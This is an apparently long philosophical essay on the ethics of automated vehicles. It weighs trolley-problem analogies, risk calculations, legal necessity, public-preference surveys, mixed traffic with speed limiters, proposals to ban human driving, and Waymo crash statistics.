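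Some philosophers would rather the car did not swerve. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, considers the interest in these dilemmas misplaced, given how little information a car would have in such a situation. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that automated cars should not swerve in dilemma cases even if it is permissible to divert the trolley. If every car followed that advice, each would hit whoever was already in its path rather than pick out a motorcyclist because of her helmet. The manufacturer would still have to decide how much room the car leaves a cyclist or a small car in ordinary driving.

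## Whether the trolley problem is a guide to programming cars

If Lawlor is right, diverting a trolley and swerving a car must differ in some morally important way. Philosophers disagree about how large that difference is, and therefore about whether half a century of writing on the trolley problem can help people who program cars.

### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, a driverless trolley is heading toward five people who are stuck on the track. You are standing next to a switch that can send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, you are on a bridge over the track beside a very large man. If you push him off, his body will stop the trolley, killing him but saving the five. Most people think you may pull the switch but may not push the man, although both choices kill one person to save five.

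People often call these cases "the trolley problem", but the philosophers who made them famous meant something more specific. For Judith Jarvis Thomson, the problem is to explain why it is permissible to sacrifice one person in the first case but not in the second. Frances Kamm defines it more broadly, as the problem of why some people, using some methods, may kill a smaller number to save a larger number, while others, using other methods, may not. Her version includes a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy patient for his organs.

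The trolley problem is mainly about explaining verdicts that most people already accept, whereas a carmaker needs a verdict where people disagree. By 2015, Lin and several other writers had nonetheless compared programming self-driving cars to the trolley problem. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that the comparison is misleading because the decisions differ in who makes them and when, whether responsibility counts, and how much anyone knows about the outcome.

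### Planning ahead, and answering for the plan

In the trolley problem, the person at the switch decides alone, on the spot, and may consider only a handful of facts. Engineers, lawyers, manufacturers, risk experts and ordinary citizens all have a stake in how a car is programmed. They have to negotiate this long before any crash, and they can consider whatever they think is relevant. Nyholm and Smids therefore find it misleading to say that driverless cars make split-second decisions about life and death, since the car carries out a decision that people made earlier. A human driver who suddenly has to choose between hitting one person and hitting five is closer to the person at the switch than a programmer is. Nyholm and Smids also suggest that the timing may affect which moral standard is appropriate, since it may be reasonable for a planner to aim to minimise expected deaths but harsh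 to judge a frightened driver by that standard.

This contrast is real but not complete. In a 1996 book, Kamm imagined an ambulance that someone has to program in advance, either to always rush dying patients to hospital, even if that means hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. Nyholm himself mentions the example in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023). The number of people deciding also seems less important than the rest of the contrast, because a committee may still need to know, even after long negotiation, whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five.

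Responsibility is harder to add to the trolley cases. When a philosophy teacher presents the footbridge case, a student often asks whether you would go to jail for pushing the man, and the teacher usually says to ignore that. The philosopher Allen Wood objects to this. Real railways belong to companies or public agencies that are responsible for their safety, and the law forbids bystanders from touching the switches. Wood thinks the cases leave out so much of this that they are useless for real ethics, and that the main moral question is usually how anyone let the situation arise.

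Nyholm and Smids think Wood goes too far, because an unrealistic example can still serve a theoretical purpose. But they use his objection to argue, more narrowly, that a society that allows self-driving cars on its roads cannot set responsibility aside. It has to decide beforehand what the people who sell and use the cars will be responsible for, and what it must take responsibility for itself. They think choosing a crash algorithm is partly a decision about responsibility, but they don't say who should be responsible. Lawlor also bases his argument against swerving on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed.

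The people on the trolley tracks are also equally innocent. Kamm and another philosopher, Antti Kauppinen, have pointed out that people in traffic often are not. If a reckless driver causes an emergency, it may be fair for him to bear more of the danger than someone who was careful.

### Five passengers, a truck and a pedestrian

The remaining difference concerns certainty. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who works on risk, complains that moral theory mostly ignores the subject. In the trolley cases, you know that one person will die if you pull the switch and five will die if you don't, while in real dilemmas uncertainty is often a large part of the difficulty. Nyholm and Smids apply his complaint to a case of their own.

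A self-driving car is carrying five passengers when a heavy truck leaves its lane and comes straight at it. The car calculates that the collision will kill all five unless it swerves onto the sidewalk, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. The choice resembles the switch case, except that the car can't know most of these facts in advance. It may recognise the type of truck but not its load. The truck's driver may steer back or brake at the last moment, and the pedestrian may step out of the way. The road may be more slippery than the sensors indicate, and the passengers' chances depend on their age, their health and whether they are wearing seat belts.

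Nyholm and Smids say that many people may reject the swerve if it is certain to kill the pedestrian, but might accept it if his risk of death is only 1%. They don't calculate expected deaths, but we can if we assume that swerving makes the passengers completely safe, that staying in lane poses no danger to the pedestrian, and that the truck's driver is equally safe either way. The table covers two versions of the head-on crash, one certain to kill all five passengers and one that gives each a 10% risk of death.

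| Pedestrian's risk if the car swerves | Expected deaths if it swerves | Expected deaths if it stays (crash certain to kill all five) | Expected deaths if it stays (10% risk for each passenger) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 5 | 0.5 |

If the head-on crash is certain to kill everyone in the car, swerving means fewer expected deaths in every row. So someone who rejects swerving when the pedestrian's risk of death is 100% but accepts it when the risk is 1% must care about something besides expected deaths. In the milder crash, the car should stay in its lane if the pedestrian would certainly die and swerve in the other two rows. Under these assumptions, swerving reduces expected deaths whenever the pedestrian's risk is less than five times each passenger's risk.

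The calculation also leaves out what happens when the car's prediction is wrong. Suppose the truck has a 50% chance of returning to its lane in time, and the crash will kill all five if it doesn't. Staying means 2.5 expected deaths. Swerving still looks better if it is certain to kill only the pedestrian, since that means one expected death. But half the time, the car will have killed a man on the sidewalk when staying in its lane would have killed nobody.

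A low risk can also look different across a fleet. If the pedestrian's risk is 1% and this emergency happens 1,000 times, the programmer should expect about ten pedestrians to die, even though none of them faced more than a 1% risk. These calculations don't settle whether the predictability of those deaths makes each swerve harder to justify, or whether endangering the other 990 pedestrians wrongs them even though they aren't harmed. They also leave out that the passengers chose to ride in the car and the pedestrian gained nothing from it.

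### Keeling's defence of trolley cases

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that trolley cases are useful even if no car ever faces one. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes many real gases well even though it assumes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. He thinks trolley cases can similarly show which features of an act make it permissible or wrong, and that those features will usually matter in messier situations too. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a philosopher who applies a trolley principle to traffic has no independent measurement to check it against, whereas physicists can test the gas law on real gases.

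These cases can provide counterexamples. Keeling criticises Julian de Freitas and colleagues, who wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. He imagines a motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd on the sidewalk. A self-driving car can brake and let the motorcycle kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the skid. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit him, but Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake. So it seems to matter whether the car does the harm or only allows it. This is a good argument against the view that only harm matters, though de Freitas and colleagues only called avoiding harm the main safety goal.

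Keeling has a similar answer to the objection that trolley cases leave out responsibility and other real considerations. He agrees that these cases can't provide the whole answer, but argues that if killing someone is morally different from letting him die, other considerations don't erase that difference. This seems right in general, though other facts might change how much the difference matters. For example, a carmaker presumably has some special duty to protect its passengers, which a bystander doesn't have toward the five people on the track.

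Keeling's reply about risk uses the standard model of decisions under uncertainty. For each way the world might turn out, ω₁ to ωₙ, the software has a probability, cr(ω), and a moral value for the outcome, u(x). It then picks the act with the highest total of cr(ω₁)u(x₁) + … + cr(ωₙ)u(xₙ). Trolley cases don't help determine the probabilities, but he thinks they help determine the values, which the calculation requires.

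In the truck case, suppose the programmer gives the death of a passenger in the head-on crash a value of −1, but gives killing the pedestrian a value of −10, because she thinks killing is much worse than letting die. If the crash is certain to kill all five passengers, staying in lane scores −5. Swerving scores −10 if the pedestrian is certain to die, −1 if his risk is 10%, and −0.1 if it is 1%. The car should therefore stay in lane in the first case and swerve in the other two, and the better choice changes at a risk of 50%. These results match the reaction that Nyholm and Smids expect from many people, whereas counting expected deaths would not.

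Risk alone therefore doesn't make trolley cases irrelevant. But they don't show that the programmer should use a weight of 10, and with a weight of 4 the car would swerve even if the pedestrian were certain to die. Some people will also reject any fixed weight. If the pedestrian has a right not to have a car driven at him, it is strange that he should lose it once there are eleven passengers instead of five.

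Trolley theorists may disagree about whether the car should swerve to avoid the truck. Philippa Foot, who introduced the original trolley example in 1967, held that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save. Her view seems to favour staying in lane, because the truck would kill the passengers, whereas the swerving car would kill the pedestrian. Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, as Keeling presents it, allows a death that results from the same event that saves the larger number, but forbids killing someone merely as a means of saving them. This principle seems to allow the swerve, because the swerve itself saves the passengers, who would be just as safe if the sidewalk were empty. Keeling offers both ideas as examples of what designers could learn from trolley cases, but designers would still have to choose between them.

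### What if the intuitions are unreliable?

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts much of Keeling's argument but doubts that anyone can put it into practice. He thinks a convincing principle behind people's reactions to trolley cases would probably apply to cars as well, but philosophers haven't agreed on one after decades of trying. Some of the reactions also look arbitrary. Most people object to pushing the man off the footbridge, but in a study by the psychologist Joshua Greene, a majority accepted pulling a switch to drop him through a trapdoor onto the track. It is hard to see how the trapdoor could make his death more acceptable.

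Königs concludes that people's reactions to particular trolley cases are unreliable, and that their reactions to similar car cases probably are too. He would rather start from general judgments, for instance that drivers shouldn't shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians, or that it is less bad to hit someone who ran a red light than someone who obeyed it. He would therefore give little weight to people's reactions to the case of the elderly man on the sidewalk.

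Königs thinks car cases differ too much from trolley cases for verdicts about one to apply to the other, but are similar enough that the unreliability of our reactions to trolley cases casts doubt on our reactions to car cases. These claims are in some tension but compatible, since it takes less similarity to justify caution than to justify copying an answer. However, general judgments can also be unreliable. "Minimise deaths" sounds fine until someone mentions the surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. If we ignored all our reactions to particular cases like this, it would be harder to notice when a general rule goes wrong.

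By 2023, Nyholm viewed the comparison more favourably than he and Smids had in 2016. He still thinks it would be a mistake to rely mainly on trolley cases, but also a mistake to ignore them. He says some of the arguments for using them are probably sound, which would make the cases directly useful. Even if the arguments aren't sound, he thinks working out why a car differs from a trolley helps people see what matters about cars. He recommends combining several methods, and says philosophers who dislike trolley cases can leave them to colleagues.

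This is sensible advice, but almost any bad comparison will teach you something if you study carefully why it fails. This indirect benefit doesn't show that the trolley problem deserves as much attention as it has received.

### Crosswalks instead of catastrophes

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, would move much of the attention given to trolley cases to ordinary driving. He doubts that a car could often face a real trolley case, because such a case requires both an unavoidable collision and enough control to choose who gets hurt. A car whose systems have failed may have no control. A working car moving slowly may be able to choose, but hitting a wall would probably injure its passenger rather than kill her, so the choice is not between one death and another. At a speed that would kill her, the car may have no time to do anything useful.

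Himmelreich presents this only as a worry, since it depends on engineering facts that he doesn't claim to settle. The truck case seems to be at least a partial exception, because much of the force in a head-on crash can come from the truck. A slow car might therefore have good control and still face a deadly collision. Himmelreich also says that rarity is not enough reason to dismiss trolley cases, because rare events will happen eventually and the car has to do something when they do.

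His positive argument is stronger. When a car approaches a crosswalk where a parked van blocks the view, a human driver slows down by feel, but a programmer has to know how much the car should slow down, given the car behind it and the chance that someone is about to step out. The programmer's choice is also a general policy, as in Liu's argument about fleets.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet of self-driving cars approaches crosswalks 10 million times a year, and that driving more slowly adds two seconds to each approach and prevents one serious collision a year. Passengers would lose a total of about 5,600 hours a year to prevent that collision. Most people would probably accept this, but they might not accept ten times the delay for the same benefit. No single crosswalk presents a dilemma, and most pedestrians will never know that someone decided how fast the cars should approach.

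Himmelreich adds that safety is not the only value at stake. Hard braking and acceleration affect noise, emissions and the flow of traffic. If cars become very good at yielding, cities might let pedestrians cross anywhere, and someone would have to decide whether pedestrians must signal before they step out. Trolley cases leave out these issues. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that the discussion has mostly been about how to program cars for accidents, although these cars raise many other ethical questions.

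Still, the two kinds of case overlap somewhat. Deciding how slowly to approach the crosswalk means comparing a small risk of death for a pedestrian with a small inconvenience to many passengers. Keeling could reasonably say that his question about values comes up here too. But the pedestrian's death would be an accident that the car failed to prevent, so the difference between killing one person and letting five die is little help. The decision mostly requires a view about acceptable risk.

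### Cars that learn to drive

The argument so far has mostly assumed that someone can write down what the car should do. The philosopher Derek Leben, for example, has proposed an algorithm that compares each person's chance of survival under every option and picks the option whose worst-off person has the best chance. If the head-on crash is certain to kill the five passengers and the pedestrian has a 90% chance of surviving a swerve, the car swerves. If the swerve is certain to kill the pedestrian, the worst chance is zero either way and the rule gives no answer, even though one option kills five people and the other kills one.

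Himmelreich calls this a top-down approach, because explicit principles control the car's behaviour. In a bottom-up approach, a neural network learns to drive from examples, and there may be no readable rule behind a particular manoeuvre. He warns that philosophers may be writing rules for a kind of car that engineers aren't building. Keeling considers this a decisive objection to algorithms that take trolley cases as inputs. He also thinks these algorithms rely on information the car may not have, such as the exact number of people involved.

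Himmelreich and Keeling wrote in 2018 and 2019 about engineering approaches in general, and neither examined a particular company's software, so their argument doesn't establish whether the cars on the road in 2026 contain explicit crash priorities. A car could combine learned driving with a few fixed rules. A further question is what would follow if a car had no such rules.

A car with a learned system can still favour some people over others, even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to. Suppose engineers put the system through the truck case 1,000 times in a simulator and it swerves 800 times. The system has a tendency to favour its passengers over pedestrians, and the company now knows about it. The company can release the car, or change the training and test it again. The ethical decision is then less about what to write in the program than about which examples to train on, which mistakes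 to penalise and which test results to accept. Nyholm and Smids's point about planning still mostly holds, because people make these decisions in advance and can consider whatever they like.

Keeling's proposal is also defensible in a weaker form. He distinguishes a decision procedure, a method for deciding what to do, from a criterion of rightness, which explains why an act is right. Designers can use the distinction between killing and letting die to judge a car's behaviour even if the car doesn't reason about it. But they can then apply it only to patterns in the test results, and a system that behaves well in 1,000 simulated emergencies may behave differently in the next one.

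A car that learns from average human driving could also copy differences in how drivers treat pedestrians. Himmelreich cites studies that found drivers yield differently depending on the pedestrian's age and race and on income. People may also behave differently around a driverless car, for instance by stepping out in front of it because they expect it to stop, and records of human driving would not prepare the car for that.

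### The law of necessity

Filippo Santoni de Sio, one of the two philosophers behind the Delft theory of control, suggested in 2017 that programmers might learn more from how judges decide cases than from the trolley problem. Courts have to rule on real emergencies even though people disagree about moral theory. He looks at the doctrine of necessity in English and American law, which sometimes allows a person to do something normally criminal to prevent a greater evil.

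Courts apply the doctrine fairly generously in property cases. An American court cleared a truck driver who had damaged someone's property to avoid hitting an oncoming vehicle. But judges have been much stricter about killing. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a dying shipmate.

The English Court of Appeal was more permissive in *Re A* (2001). It authorised surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker one. The stronger twin had about a 94% chance of surviving the operation, and without it both girls would probably have died within months. One judge explicitly relied on necessity. The case was unusual because the weaker twin's body was endangering her sister, the weaker twin would have died soon anyway, and a court approved the operation in advance after hearing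 the evidence.

The elderly pedestrian meets none of these conditions. He isn't a danger to the passengers, he would have lived if the car had stayed in its lane, and no judge has considered his case. If the swerve is certain to kill him, the doctrine gives it little support, however many passengers it saves. It would give more support to swerving through a garden fence. The law on killing is less helpful when the risk of death is 10% or 1%, because the court cases concern people who deliberately caused a death, and ordinary driving always puts someone at some risk.

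Santoni de Sio also notes that the law distinguishes a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which leaves the act wrong but removes the blame. If necessity were only an excuse for people whose will gave way under terrible pressure, a programmer with months to think could hardly use it and would need a justification. This supports Lin's view that programmers face a higher standard than startled drivers. The surgeons in *Re A* also acted after careful thought, so planning doesn't rule out a justification.

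Courts are also reluctant to add up lives as though they were interchangeable. Santoni de Sio finds several reasons for this in the legal literature. There may be no common measure for the value of different lives, a person in an emergency may lack the facts to compare them, or people may have rights that cannot be traded against one another. Better sensors might supply some of the missing facts, but they would not address the objection based on rights.

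This approach is attractive mainly because it might get people to agree on how cars should behave without first agreeing on moral theory. Keeling (2018), in *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions*, argues that Santoni de Sio's answer does not achieve this. The approach does face a difficulty, because someone still has to decide which features of the old cases matter for cars. A person who thinks lives should count equally may see *Re A* as a sensible step toward saving the greater number, while someone who stresses rights may see it as a narrow exception. Legal precedent seems more useful for showing what a programmer could currently defend in court than for showing what the law should be.

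### What the public told researchers

While philosophers argued about the analogy, a group of psychologists and behavioural economists asked people what they wanted from self-driving cars. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited between 182 and 451 US residents for each survey through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each person 25 cents.

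In the first survey, 76% of participants said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in the second survey, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save only one pedestrian. Even when participants imagined a family member in the car with them, they tended to consider it moral to sacrifice the passengers to save a larger group.

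They were much less willing to buy such a car. In the third survey, people rated how likely they were to buy a car on a scale that went up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protects its passengers, but only 19 for one that minimises casualties, when they pictured themselves and a family member as the ones it would sacrifice. In the fourth, people divided 100 points among different algorithms. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

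Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone might be better off if all cars minimised casualties, but each buyer is tempted to get one that protects her. Regulation is the usual solution, so the last two surveys asked about it. Participants tended to oppose a law requiring cars to minimise casualties, and their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. The researchers worried that such a law could lead to more deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of safer cars.

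The gap is large, but it comes from people in 2015 imagining a purchase that none of them could make. In late 2026 most driverless rides are in taxis, so it might be more relevant to ask whether people would ride in one for ten minutes. The surveys also described deaths that were certain to happen. Krügel and Uhl's participants divided small risks instead, and they gave much the same answers when they imagined being inside the car. People may be more willing to accept a slightly higher risk than to buy a car that they expect to sacrifice them.

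The same group then set up the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors cartoon-like pictures of a self-driving car about to crash. Each picture offered two outcomes, such as killing three grandfathers or four toddlers, and visitors chose one. Millions of people around the world took part. Nyholm reports that the results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018 varied between countries, for example on whether to spare the young over the old and whether people who break traffic laws should lose some protection. These results are useful for studying how moral attitudes differ, but it is much less clear that carmakers should act on them.

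### What public preferences can justify

The researchers had a practical argument for their surveys. If self-driving cars eventually save many lives, it is important that people use them, and people may refuse if the cars behave in ways they find unacceptable. This is a good reason to find out what people think. But if it is also a reason to program cars accordingly, it would count in favour of a racist crash algorithm that made cars more popular, and hardly anyone would accept that. The argument therefore needs limits that don't come from a survey.

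In his 2018 overview, Nyholm gives three reasons not to treat survey answers as premises in a moral argument. Most people had little experience with self-driving cars and may change their minds. They stated a preference without having to justify it. And their attitudes seemed inconsistent, because they wanted other people's cars to minimise harm and their own to protect them. The last point is a little unfair to the participants. Many said that a car that would sacrifice its occupants to minimise harm was more moral, but that they didn't want to buy one. Someone can think that everyone should pay a tax and still hope to avoid it, which may be selfish but isn't a contradiction.

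Other critics object to the whole exercise. The philosopher John Harris thinks a society should settle life-and-death questions through slow moral and legal deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoon scenarios. Nassim JafariNaimi objects that such dilemmas reduce ethics to numbers and leave out the uncertainty and long-term effects of real decisions. Her criticism fits the Moral Machine better than the trolley literature, since Foot, Thomson and Kamm all used trolley cases to argue that numbers are not all that matters morally.

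Himmelreich agrees that people's views should matter, but he sees this as a political question. People disagree deeply about crash dilemmas and will probably go on disagreeing, so they need a compromise they can all accept, even if many think it morally second best. This differs from adding up clicks on a website, because a majority could vote for cars to hit old people first, whereas a fair compromise would have to be acceptable to old people too.

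Keeling accepts that a policy for crashes needs broad public support, but denies that support is enough to make it right. Most people accept laws that rest partly on moral arguments, such as laws against murder and theft, so he sees no reason to keep such arguments out of this debate. Legislators can learn from a survey that many people wouldn't buy a car that might sacrifice them, but they would still have to decide how much extra danger they may impose on pedestrians to win those buyers over.

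## Automated cars and human drivers on the same roads

A self-driving car may never face a crash dilemma, but it has to deal with human drivers on almost every trip. Nyholm and Smids (2018) argue in *Automated cars meet human drivers* that this mixed traffic raises its own ethical questions. They expect it to last, because replacing the old cars will take a long time and may result in a permanent mixture of vehicles with different kinds of automation.

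### Why cautious cars and flexible drivers misread each other

Nyholm and Smids describe automated cars as braking gently, waiting a long time behind a cyclist before passing, and stopping completely at every stop sign. People drive just well enough to get where they are going, which often involves speeding or following too closely.

Automated cars and human drivers also have trouble predicting each other. An automated car has to predict what a driver will do from outward signs such as speed and position, and in 2015 the traffic psychologists Roald van Loon and Marieke Martens wrote that nobody could yet say precisely which of these signs indicate safe behaviour. Human drivers rely on habit, eye contact and hand gestures, which don't work with an automated car. A driver waiting behind one at a junction may expect it to pull out when a person would, and so roll forward and hit it. To avoid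 this, drivers need one set of expectations for ordinary cars and another for automated ones.

The earliest crashes fit this account. There were just under 20 in 2015, and in most of them a conventional car ran into the back of a slow-moving automated car. Newer evidence is more favourable to automated cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, the taxis ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind only 40% less often than human-driven cars, and because this figure rests on 13 crashes, it is compatible with no difference at all. So Waymo's cars don't seem to be hit from behind more often than other cars, but their advantage is much smaller when the driver who has to anticipate is human. This is partly unavoidable,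 since even a perfect driver can't do much about the car behind.

People may also take advantage of how predictable the cars are. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, expect drivers to cut in front of automated cars once they know the cars will always give way. Making the cars more predictable would not help and might make this worse.

### A car that keeps to the limit

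Suppose a self-driving car joins a road where the speed limit is 50 mph and everyone else is driving at 60. If it stays at 50, a driver 150 feet behind will close the gap in about ten seconds. An attentive driver will slow down or change lanes, but one who is reading a message may not.

Engineers could let automated cars break the speed limit. A consultant to a Dutch government programme called this "naughty software", and the engineering researchers Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton argue that automated cars should treat traffic rules as flexibly as people do, because drivers won't accept cars that don't. In 2014 Google was reportedly willing to let its cars exceed the limit by up to 10 mph (16 km/h) where that was safer. A car driving at 60 mph instead of 50 may no longer hold up faster traffic, but it carries 44% more energy into a collision and needs 44% more distance to brake. Nyholm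 and Smids object that speeding imposes more risk than the public has democratically agreed to accept. They think that people and machines should adapt to each other's driving only where that driving is lawful and morally acceptable.

Another possibility is to involve the person in the car. Nyholm and Smids imagine a large branch blocking the lane on an empty road, where the only way around is across a double line. Software may struggle to judge whether to break the rule, but an adult in the car can see at once that crossing is safe, and could approve the manoeuvre without taking over all the driving. This helps less when the surrounding traffic is speeding. A passenger who presses a button to make the car match the traffic only takes over the decision to speed from the engineer. Handing her the wheel in the middle of a dangerous merge may demand too much of her. Alexander Hevelke and Julian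 Nida-Rümelin argue that it is unfair to require people to take over in an emergency when most can't react in time. Nyholm and Smids agree, but think easier tasks can be fair.

The remaining option is to slow human drivers down. A speed limiter, also called intelligent speed adaptation, stops a car from exceeding the local speed limit. If every conventional car had one, traffic would be doing 50 and the self-driving car could merge without breaking the law. Lower speeds would also give human drivers and automated systems more time to correct wrong predictions about each other. Alcohol interlocks, which keep a drunk driver from starting the car, would likewise bring human driving closer to the standard of self-driving cars. Owners could add limiters to most existing cars at a reasonable cost. Nyholm and Smids suspect that people resist the idea mainly out of a bias toward the status quo.

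Speed limiters are the best solution in this example, but only a legislature can require them. Until it does, the carmaker has to pick a speed on a road full of speeding drivers. Nyholm and Smids object that the safety argument for naughty software overlooks the option of changing human driving. That is a good reply to a government, but a weaker one to a company that has to release its software this year, if the slower car would cause more injuries.

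*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, a later response to Nyholm and Smids, interprets the drawbacks of all these strategies as a lack of human control over some part of the traffic system. The paper proposes designs that keep people in control while giving drivers less to do.

### Freedom, privacy and fairness

A Canadian truck driver went to court over an order to use a speed limiter, arguing that it violated his fundamental freedoms. He won at first, but another court overturned the decision. Nyholm and Smids agree with the later ruling. They argue that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to endanger other people by speeding, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do it. An interviewee in Streetsblog USA's *Six Arguments Against Speed Limiting Technology and How to Quash Them* (2022) similarly says that "no one is restricting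 your ability to drive legally".

This is mostly right, but breaking the law can be morally permissible. A father driving a badly injured child to hospital on an empty road at night may be morally free to speed even if the law makes no exception for him. An override button would let him do so, but it would also let everyone else speed. The argument also can't justify limiters on its own, because it would equally justify a phone that blocked libellous messages. Nobody has a right to send such messages, yet most people would object to the phone. The case for limiters therefore depends on how many people are hurt by speeding and how little a limiter interferes with anything else.

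The legal theorists Henry Hart and Albert Sacks thought that human dignity includes applying the law to oneself, which a driver can't do with speed limits if the car makes speeding impossible. Nyholm and Smids reply that safety matters more than this in traffic, that drivers would still have many other rules to obey by choice, and that laws protecting people's lives also support their dignity.

A speed limiter can get the local speed limit from a stored map or a camera that reads road signs, without sending any data. Streetsblog USA describes the fear that limiters will report every trip to the government as a common misconception. But a manufacturer could build one that keeps records, so a law requiring limiters should specify what data companies may collect.

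Fairness seems to favour limiters on the whole. Pedestrians and cyclists bear much of the danger from speeding and get none of the time it saves. Nyholm and Smids add that safer mixed traffic could open up car travel to more elderly and disabled people. They also consider a suggestion that drivers agree by contract to use limiters in return for being allowed to drive manually, but point out that people like the truck driver would refuse to sign. The cost is a harder problem. Someone who drives an old car because she can't afford a new one would have to pay for the equipment unless the government did.

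Their last argument is that if automated cars turn out to be much safer, anyone who still drives manually is choosing the more dangerous option, and should either switch or accept extra precautions such as a speed limiter.

### Human drivers as drunk robots

Sparrow and Howard go further, arguing that the law should stop people from driving once driverless cars can provide the same trip at less risk to third parties. In their view, people may risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to endanger others who haven't consented. The public accepts some danger from cars for the sake of transport and convenience but resents danger that those goods don't require, which is why laws against drunk driving are popular. A person who drives when a safer driverless car could make the trip adds danger for no good reason, which they say makes her the moral equivalent of a drunk robot. But until driverless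 cars are safer than people, Sparrow and Howard think it is unethical to sell them.

They expect lawsuits to push legislators in this direction. A pedestrian could sue a driver who injured her while manually driving a car that could drive itself, arguing that taking the wheel was negligent. Another victim could sue the manufacturer for offering manual control at all.

The claim about unnecessary risk is probably the weakest premise. Societies tolerate a lot of unnecessary danger in transport, as Sparrow and Howard admit when they mention that lower speed limits would save lives. Speed limiters are an even closer comparison, because they would also save many lives, yet few people demand them. Sparrow and Howard reply that limiters feel like a restriction, whereas driverless cars free people from a chore, so the public will have less sympathy for people who refuse driverless cars. This may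 be a good political prediction, but it isn't a moral reason to ban human driving before requiring limiters.

The premise that driving yourself serves no purpose beyond transport is also doubtful. Michael Dorf, writing in Verdict (2016), notes that some people would feel unsafe in a self-driving car, even if they were wrong, and compares them to people afraid of flying. We let nervous flyers drive long distances although flying is safer. Their driving endangers other people on the road as well as themselves, which strengthens the comparison.

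People's enjoyment of driving is easier to accommodate. The Conversation's *Driverless cars once they’re on the road human drivers should be banned* compares driving to smoking, which many people enjoy but may not do in public places where it harms others. It suggests setting aside safe places to drive for fun. *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* also supports removing human drivers from regular traffic once automated cars are significantly safer, and looks for ways to reconcile this with people's fondness for driving.

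A ban on human driving would also raise the privacy problem again, since the company running a driverless car may know where every passenger goes. The magazine Reason takes this worry seriously but argues that phones and payment cards already reveal so much that a right to drive would protect little privacy. It recommends legal limits on government access to location data, which would protect both drivers and passengers.

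### What the crash figures show

The argument also depends on driverless cars being safer than human drivers, and there is now good evidence that Waymo's are. The company's analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. The table compares the injury crashes of Waymo's cars with the number the company would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The first row is calculated from Waymo's published rates.

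| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Sparrow and Howard's argument is about third parties, so the rows for pedestrians and cyclists matter most. At these rates, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year on city streets would be in a crash that injures a pedestrian about once in 290 years, compared with once in about 3,900 years for a Waymo car. The difference is tiny for any one driver, but a million such drivers would have roughly 3,400 of these crashes a year, compared with 260 for Waymo cars. The case for drunk-driving laws also rests largely on the total harm, because most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone.

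Teoh and colleagues, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provide an independent check. Companies have had to report even trivial bumps, whereas human drivers often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo had 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo was safer for either group. The evidence that Waymo is safer for pedestrians and cyclists comes from the company's larger and more recent sample.

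The results also vary by place. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 76% reduction in Phoenix, a 35% reduction in San Francisco, and a slight increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Both analyses leave out freeways, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate the same rates for them.

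About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. They warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse this benefit. At Waymo's rates, 5.6 driverless miles produce about as many injury crashes as one human-driven mile. Empty trips are therefore unlikely to cancel the gain when a robotaxi replaces a private car, but a ride that replaces a train journey adds risk even without empty trips.

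### From an average to a duty

All of these figures compare Waymo with human drivers as a group, including those who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A careful driver could reasonably say that the average doesn't describe her. If everyone drives the same distance and 20% of drivers account for 80% of injury crashes, the other drivers have 0.94 injury crashes per million miles, still more than Waymo's 0.67. If the worst 20% account for 90% of the crashes, the others have 0.47 and are safer than Waymo. Nobody knows which split is closer to the truth, partly because no good records exist of how many miles people drive while impaired.

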